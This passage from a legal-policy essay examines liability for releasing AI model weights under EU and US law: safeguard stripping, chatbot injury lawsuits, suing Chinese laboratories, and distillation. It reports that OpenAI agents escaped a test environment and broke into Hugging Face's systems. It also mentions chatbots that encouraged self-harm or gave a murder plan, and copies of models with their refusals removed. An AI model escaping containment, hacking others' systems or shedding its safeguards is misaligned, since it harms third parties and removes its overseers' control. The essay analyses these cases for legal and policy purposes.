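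As a last resort, a victim can ask a distributor to name a responsible business in the EU or the distributor it got the product from. If the distributor doesn't answer within a month, it is liable itself. Hugging Face supplies models to Europeans as part of its business, so it might count as a distributor. But the directive generally spares online platforms that act only as intermediaries, which is how Hugging Face would describe itself.

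| Releaser | Exempt from no-fault liability? | How clear is the text? |
|---|---|---|
| University | Yes | Clear |
| Company selling cloud services around its model | Probably not | Unclear |
| Company taking personal data for marketing | No | Clear |
| Chinese laboratory that sells API access | Probably not | Unclear, and collecting damages may be hard |

As in American products liability law, the income that makes a release worthwhile is also evidence that the release is commercial. A company deciding whether to publish a model therefore gains little from the exemption.

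### Whether weights count as open-source software

The directive's recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, and most developers who release weights keep their training code private. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, presents this description alongside the one in the AI Act, which fits models much better because it requires public weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A court might use the AI Act's description, but the directive doesn't require it to.

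It is uncertain whether weights on their own are software. The directive names AI systems, but under the AI Act a model is only one component of a system. Hacker and Holweg assume in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the directive covers models. They are probably right, since it covers even design files for 3D printers. If a flaw in a commercially supplied gun file made the printed pistol explode in its owner's hand, the owner could claim against the file's publisher.

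The licences for Llama, Kimi K3 and Ergo all limit who may use the model or what it may be used for, so models released under them probably don't qualify as open source.

Falling outside the open-source exemption may not matter much in practice, because a manufacturer is liable only if it supplied the product in the course of a commercial activity, whatever the licence. A university whose licence bans using its model for weapons research might not qualify for the exemption, but it could still avoid liability by proving that it never placed a product on the market. It would have to prove this without the recitals' favourable presumptions about open-source software.

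### When a business builds a free model into its product

Suppose a Dutch toymaker puts the university's model into a talking bear, and the bear tells a child to swallow a battery. Because the toymaker sold the bear, it is liable for the whole injury, even if the fault was in the model. The university owes nothing under the directive, so the toymaker pays all the compensation itself unless national law makes someone else share it.

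If the toymaker had used the cloud company's model instead, the family could claim the full amount from either company. Whichever paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A licence disclaimer might affect that claim between the companies, since the directive's ban on disclaimers protects only the injured person. The directive also lets a small software firm agree with its business customers that they will not seek to recover compensation from it.

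If a company sells online access to a free model under its own name, people injured by a defect can claim from the company even if the model itself was exempt.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer, but is not liable for defects in parts that the changes did not affect. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the danger or changes the nature of the danger.

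This definition works badly for models stripped of their safeguards. Removing safeguards makes a model more dangerous, but a careful releaser will have foreseen the removal, so the change is arguably not substantial. The directive also treats changes that the manufacturer authorises as within the manufacturer's control, which could include nearly all changes under an Apache or MIT licence. On a literal reading, a business selling a stripped copy might not count as the manufacturer, while the company that released the original could not argue that the defect arose later. A court might well reject this reading, since a general licence is different from consent to a particular change. Amazon, which forbids users to bypass Ergo's safeguards, would have a stronger case that stripped copies are outside its control.

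The academics Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act to decide which changes are substantial. The Act is unclear because its rule on modification covers systems it classes as high-risk, and only a recital discusses changes to general-purpose models. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on those models, proposed that a modifier take on the duties of a "provider", the Act's term for a developer, if the modification used at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission kept that fraction as a guide in its July 2025 guidelines. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁴, far more than it takes to strip the safeguards.

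Hacker and Holweg keep the one-third threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong after the change. If the scan reveals a major new risk, the modifier counts as a provider however little computing power it used. Fine-tuning a model on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, but a similar amount of training on hate speech would not. Altering the weights to remove refusals would typically count as a substantial modification. Any modifier that becomes a provider under the AI Act would also become a manufacturer under the directive if it supplied the modified model commercially.

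The test would catch dangerous changes that a computing threshold misses. But a small firm would have to judge what counts as a major risk before it knew whether the rules applied. Hacker and Holweg also accept that only the EU's highest court can settle how the AI Act treats modifiers. A hobbyist who gives away a stripped copy and earns nothing would still not count as a manufacturer.

Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility between the two companies by testing the original model. If it does not produce the harmful answer often enough to be statistically significant, the modifier alone should pay. Open weights make this test easier, because anyone with a copy can rerun the original years later. The test would favour a releaser whose safeguards work well until someone removes them, since the original model would refuse and the modifier would be held liable. Hacker and Holweg note that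 a developer can still be liable under ordinary tort law if it failed to guard against foreseeable alterations.

### Defects that appear after release

The directive is harder on closed developers in one respect. A manufacturer that can still supply updates generally remains responsible for defects its updates introduce and for failing to provide updates needed for safety. If OpenAI had released its flattering version of GPT-4o under these rules and it had led a user to self-harm, OpenAI could not have avoided liability by showing that the first version was safe.

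A releaser that keeps publishing new versions may have similar duties. But the recitals excuse a manufacturer when the owner fails to install a safety update, and a court can reduce the damages of a victim who carelessly ignored one. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce what a company owes for problems that appear later, though not for defects present from the start.

### Why deliberate misuse fits poorly

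The directive covers the hospital patients' physical injuries. It also bars courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the ground that someone else's act contributed to the damage. But that rule helps only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The recitals give the example of a criminal who exploits a security flaw in a product. If the gang got in through a flaw in the hospital's software, the patients could use this rule against the company that made the software. A defect in the model may be harder to show, because the model did what the gang wanted.

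Courts must consider foreseeable misuse when they decide whether a product is defective, but the recitals' examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. Another recital refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not describe an attack on a hospital, since the attack would be unlawful even if it was predictable.

The patients might do better by relying on the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the directive, a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the releaser never considered what a stripped copy could do, the patients could argue that it broke such a rule. No court has ruled on this argument. When a case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the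 directive also lets a victim show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. That would help the patients explain how the model worked, but it would not help them prove which model the gang had used.

The teenager's parents have a much better claim if a business released the model. Their son used the model as the company published it, and manufacturers must anticipate children's behaviour. Once the parents showed that their claim was plausible, the court could order the company to hand over its test results, and would presume a defect if the company refused. If a university had released the model and it was exempt, the parents would have to prove carelessness under national law.

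### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims of that kind easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It would also have covered harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Hacker and Holweg think the withdrawal may have been hasty and say it leaves a significant gap. But the proposal would have done little for victims when they can't find the modifier or the modifier can't pay.

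Interest revived in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly got into other organisations' systems during tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law. He names Kim van Sparrentak (Green), Brando Benifei (Socialist) and Axel Voss (centre-right).

Most of the disagreement follows party lines, though. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate that October in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The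 Act lets regulators investigate and fine developers, but it does not itself compensate victims.

Van Sparrentak's proposal would make developers liable for accidents that happen before a model is released, and their liability would be the same whether they later published the weights or kept them private.

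## Who has been sued, and who has released weights

If publishing weights lets a company avoid damages, we would expect people hurt by AI to sue mostly companies that run closed models, and some of those companies to release their weights in response. Most of the lawsuits are too recent to have produced rulings, but by December 2026 there were enough suits and releases to check both predictions.

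### The chatbot cases

The largest group of injury suits concerns ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending against OpenAI in June 2026. One of the first came from the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot. They sued that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

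Later suits cover more kinds of harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot gave a North Carolina woman a personalised plan for killing her husband. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for suicides and mass shootings. In September, it asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further.

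OpenAI ran the model in all of these cases, so the families knew whom to sue, and the user's account usually held a record of the conversations. Character.AI, which settled *Garcia* before trial, also ran its own service. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, which removes one of the strongest protections a closed developer might have hoped for. But a defendant that is easy to find may still be unable to pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

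Closed companies also have defences based on their contracts with users. Four people are suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images that its Grok chatbot made of them. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes xAI's argument that the three who use X, Musk's social network, had accepted terms requiring any lawsuit to be filed in Texas. A judge refused in September to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A company that publishes weights under the MIT licence, without requiring anyone to open an account, could not make this argument.

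### Suits that ask for an injunction

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the breach in a California court on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off the agents' safeguards against hacking and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

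LASST relies on California's computer-access law and its Unfair Competition Law. Under the competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, and they can seek an injunction or the return of their money but not damages. LASST claims it diverted staff and resources to respond to the incident, a type of loss that California's highest court accepted in 2023 when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. A state law passed in 2025 bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own.

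The form of release makes no difference to this case, because the agents were running inside OpenAI during testing. A company planning to publish the same model could have run the same test with the same result.

Four nonprofits filed a broader suit on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and from letting AI direct research into more capable AI, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*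 (2026). Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks it will be much harder to show that a court may suspend a whole field of technology. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights, but the nonprofits object to building frontier systems whether or not the developer releases the weights. The nonprofits did not sue Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese laboratory.

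### An injury suit against a releaser

One class action seeks damages from a company that released model weights, over what other people built with them. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a California federal court in March, named only xAI as a defendant. The plaintiffs, young women and girls, alleged that people had used Grok to make sexual images of them as children. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which released the Stable Diffusion image models.

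According to Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that leads the case, Stability AI trained early versions on a dataset known to contain images of child sexual abuse. The plaintiffs say the company added stronger restrictions to a later version, found that users disliked them, and removed them from the next release. App makers then used that release to build "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* gives much the same account. Stability AI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove any of these claims.

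The case is similar to the hospital patients' claim. Strangers downloaded the weights, got around the protections and harmed people who had never used the model, and the victims are suing the developer. The allegation about the restrictions, if true, is also the kind of evidence a negligence claim needs, because it would show that Stability AI had a safer design, used it, and gave it up to attract users.

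However, the plaintiffs do not depend on negligence, because one of their claims is under Masha's Law. This federal statute lets people who were victims of certain child exploitation crimes as minors collect either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. A class of 1,000 people could claim $150 million without proving what each person lost. Few other victims of an AI model have a statute like that, so a win here would not show that the hospital patients could win too.

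Stability AI's liability will also be difficult to prove. Both plaintiffs who joined in July say the abuser used Grok. The lawyers need a plaintiff whose images came from an app built on Stable Diffusion, and they must show which model the app ran.

| Lawsuit | Kind of access | What the plaintiffs want | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT injury suits | Closed service | Mostly damages | More than 20 pending in June 2026, with others since |
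| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Closed service | Damages | Settled in January 2026 |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Agents inside OpenAI, before any release | Injunction | Filed in September 2026 |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Development of frontier models | A freeze | Filed in November 2026 |
| Class action against xAI and Stability AI | Closed service, and apps built on open weights | Damages and an injunction | Stability AI added in July 2026 |

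San Francisco had earlier sued the app makers rather than the companies that had released the models. In the complaint, the San Francisco City Attorney (2024) attributes the spread of nudify sites to the adaptation of open-source image models. Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco brings lawsuit over AI deepfake pornography* (2024) reports that the city sued over 16 of these sites.

### Why there are so few suits over downloaded models

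No injury suit over a downloaded text model seems to have reached an American court by December 2026. That fits the prediction that developers who release weights escape liability, but there would probably be no such suits even if the prediction were wrong, because far fewer people talk to downloaded models than to ChatGPT.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so twenty suits is one for every 40 million users. Nobody knows how many people regularly talk to text models on their own computers. If the figure is 10 million, and they come to harm and sue at the same rate, the expected number of lawsuits would be 0.25. The chance of seeing none would be about 78%, even if the law treated those who release weights exactly like OpenAI.

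The people who use downloaded models may also be less vulnerable. Running one still takes some technical confidence, and the users are probably older on average than the teenagers in the ChatGPT cases. People who want a companion usually find one in an app, where they deal with the deployer rather than the releaser.

In 2023 a Belgian widow blamed her husband's suicide on a chatbot called Eliza, which he had used through an app called Chai. The app's maker, Chai Research, had built Eliza by fine-tuning GPT-J, the early open model that also reportedly powered WormGPT. Nobody seems to have sued EleutherAI, the nonprofit that released GPT-J, over the death. A suit would have been difficult because Chai Research had trained the model further, chosen how to present it and run the service.

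Missing evidence explains the gap better for crimes than for self-harm. Scam victims cannot see what a scammer asked a model on his own computer. But a teenager's parents may find his conversations saved on his laptop, much as the Raines found their son's on his phone. If many people were coming to harm this way, some families should be able to prove which model was involved.

Lawyers may also turn such cases away before filing, since they would have to pay for experts long before a court decided whether free weights are a product. That would support the claim that releasers owe less in practice, but court records don't include cases that were never filed.

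Copyright owners have been more willing to sue. A judge let most of Getty Images' suit against Stability AI go ahead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty accuses the company of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. Artists have also sued, and a court let them argue, partly because of remarks by Stability AI's chief executive, that the company had induced other people's infringement, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). Copyright claims over training are much easier to bring, because the copying happened inside the company and nobody has to trace a download. Open release therefore does not protect a company when victims can prove what it did before releasing the weights.

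### Why companies opened or closed their models

Companies give mostly commercial reasons for releasing or withholding weights. In a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not sell access to models, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology as it had depended on Apple's phones. A year later he told investors that some models had become too large for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. Meta's Muse models, which followed in 2026, have stayed closed.

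Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo solved 65% of the tasks, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at a tenth of the cost. Amazon also rents out computers that customers can run it on. The Next Web reported that Mistral, a Paris company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Mistral sells hosting and custom versions, especially to European governments and firms that do not want to rely on American providers. Moonshot charges large companies that resell Kimi K3, and open weights help it win foreign customers who would not send their data to China.

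Governments have encouraged these releases. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American open-weight models that could become global standards. OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the world to build on American technology. China's State Council endorsed open-source AI in a plan that August. A company that wants a government's goodwill has a reason to release weights, though none of this proves that any company would have acted differently without official support.

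Safety has mostly affected when companies release a model and what they leave out. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further tests, and Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened as models approached superintelligence. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began the four nonprofits' case, quotes him listing cyberattacks and biological risks among his concerns. It is hard to tell how much these concerns influenced Meta, since wanting to keep a model from competitors would have led to the same decision.

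No company is known to have said that it published weights to avoid liability. Saying so would be foolish, because a jury could treat the statement as proof that the company had put its own protection ahead of the public's. The timing of releases is therefore better evidence than public statements, and it doesn't support the idea. OpenAI released gpt-oss three weeks before the Raines sued, so the release cannot have been a response to the suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI has since become the AI company most heavily sued over injuries, and it still keeps its best models closed. Meta moved from open to closed models just as lawsuits over closed chatbots multiplied, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies released weights to avoid liability.

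Large 4 and Ergo came out shortly before December 9, 2026, when Europe's new product liability rules begin to apply to new products. The timing fits an attempt to stay under the older rules, but companies release open models every few weeks, and neither Mistral nor Amazon is known to have mentioned the date.

The clearest hint that legal risk affected a release is Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The New York company, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, deleted the version's page from Hugging Face in August 2024. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had found images of child abuse in the training data and urged hosts to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway gave no reason for the deletion, and other people soon reposted the model.

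### What companies tell investors

Companies are more candid in securities filings than in press releases, because shareholders can sue them for hiding serious risks. In its annual report for 2024, filed while it was still releasing Llama, Meta warned that it might be unable to see or control how outsiders used the AI technology it shared. It listed cyberattacks, illegal content and threats to people's safety among the possible misuses. It also warned that its licence terms and technical protections might not work, and that misuse by others could expose it to legal liability.

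So Meta's lawyers treated open release as a source of liability, or at least did not want investors to think it was safe. The warning is weak evidence of what Meta expected to pay, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong in this part of a filing and Meta put no figure on the risk. But it does count against the guess in the LessWrong comments that Meta was opening Llama partly to reduce its liability.

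The nonprofits' lawyers quote a filing that Anthropic, whose models are closed, made in November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A company could not pay for that much harm whether it released its weights or kept them closed.

### Suing a laboratory in Beijing

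Moonshot is one of the most important companies releasing model weights, and one of the hardest for an American victim to sue. Suppose the gang that attacked the hospital had used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the two patients could prove it. To collect their $5 million, they would need an American court with authority over Moonshot, and then a way to enforce the court's judgment.

An American court can hear any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or headquartered. In other states, the claim has to relate to something the company did there. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers in a British metal-shearing machine. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no authority over the manufacturer, which had sold its machines through an American distributor without specifically targeting New Jersey. Moonshot could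 argue that posting weights online for the whole world is even less targeted.

The patients' best answer would be *Ford v. Montana* (2021). Ford had sold the cars in other states, and later owners brought them to the states where they crashed. The court still allowed the suits because Ford advertised and sold the same models in those states. If Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 to businesses in the patients' state, the patients can argue that it serves a market there for the same product, even though the gang downloaded the weights for free.

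Foreign companies are easier to sue under federal law than under state law. If no single state's courts have authority over the company, a federal court hearing a federal claim can consider the company's dealings with the whole country when deciding whether it has authority. Ordinary negligence claims arise under state law, so the patients could not use this rule with those claims alone. Plaintiffs suing under Masha's Law could use it, as could those suing under the AI LEAD Act if Congress passed it.

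Plaintiffs must then deliver the court papers. China does not accept them by post, so they have to go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take a year or more. Delivery is faster if the company has an American subsidiary that state law treats as its agent.

Arguments over jurisdiction can delay a lawsuit for years, even when the defendant is in a friendly country. Getty sued Stability AI, which is based in London, in Delaware in February 2023. After a long dispute over whether the court had authority over the company, Getty dropped the case and sued again in California in August 2025.

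Even a judgment against Moonshot would be hard to collect. No treaty obliges China to enforce American judgments. Its courts have enforced some since 2017, on the principle that American courts do the same for Chinese ones, but they can refuse if they think the foreign court lacked authority. Z.ai has been listed since January 2026 in Hong Kong, where courts enforce foreign money judgments more readily, but only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or had agreed to its court's authority. A default judgment against a company with no American office would usually fail that test.

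Property in the United States is a better target, including any fees that large resellers of Kimi K3 owe Moonshot. If an American cloud company owed Moonshot $3 million, a court could order it to pay the patients instead, which would cover 60% of their judgment. Alibaba has more to lose because its cloud business runs data centres in California and Virginia. Mistral is easier to pursue because French courts generally enforce a foreign judgment if the dispute had a real connection with the country that issued the judgment, there was no fraud, and the result does not offend basic French principles.

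A victim may also find a local deployer to sue. In 2025 Perplexity, a search company in San Francisco, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and offered the result to its own customers. Anyone injured by that version could sue Perplexity in an American court. That would not help the hospital patients, because the gang could run the model without an American company.

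All this weakens the link between American liability and open release. Moonshot would probably pay little to American victims whether or not it released its weights, so it is very unlikely to have released them to avoid those victims' claims. Several of the most capable open models come from laboratories in the same position.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Foreign releases matter more if the models are good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open and closed models using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well as the best publicly available closed models had three months earlier. Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind.

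The gap depends on the task. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open models trailed by twice as long in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is larger than either figure suggests.

Until open-weight models match the best closed ones, the public can use a new ability only through companies that can watch for misuse and close accounts. This gives a hospital six or seven months to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before gangs can run an equally capable model in private.

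The gap also affects who could be liable. Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests, so Amazon could often argue that criminals already had a better model to download. Moonshot would rarely have that defence, because it is the first to publish new abilities. Victims would therefore have the best case against Moonshot, but they can hardly reach it in an American court.

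The nonprofits' proposed freeze would face the same problem. If a court stopped five American developers at their November 2026 level, Moonshot could keep working, and at its recent pace it would match them in about three months. But it might slow down if its progress partly depended on learning from the American models.

### Distillation

Distillation is a way of learning from another model by training on its answers. A laboratory sends a closed model, called the teacher, a large number of questions through its API and saves the replies. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the pairs of questions and answers. For a question x and an answer made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

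−[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where q is the probability the student gives to each word, given the question and the words before it. The total falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The student never needs the teacher's weights. In the original version of the method, from 2015, it also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it did not choose, but a closed developer can withhold those.

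The technique can work very well. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The same model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, without R1's answers. R1 was DeepSeek's own model, but the method is the same when the answers come from someone else's model.

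Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training models on another model's outputs, on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much it has narrowed the gap.

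Distillation can transfer an ability without its safeguards, because the laboratory training the student model chooses which of the teacher model's answers to use and can leave out the refusals. It cannot copy answers the teacher never gives, so the student learns nothing about dangerous pathogens from a closed model's refusals to discuss them. But the student can learn general skill at programming or scientific reasoning from millions of harmless answers, and can apply it to harmful tasks once someone removes the student's own safeguards.

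The closed developer would rarely owe damages for harm caused by a model distilled from its own. A patient injured through use of such a model would struggle to show that the developer was careless merely because someone had copied its answers. The threat of damages therefore gives the developer little reason to prevent distillation. Its main reason is commercial, because distilled models compete with its own, and it can sue the laboratory that made the copy for breaking its terms of service.
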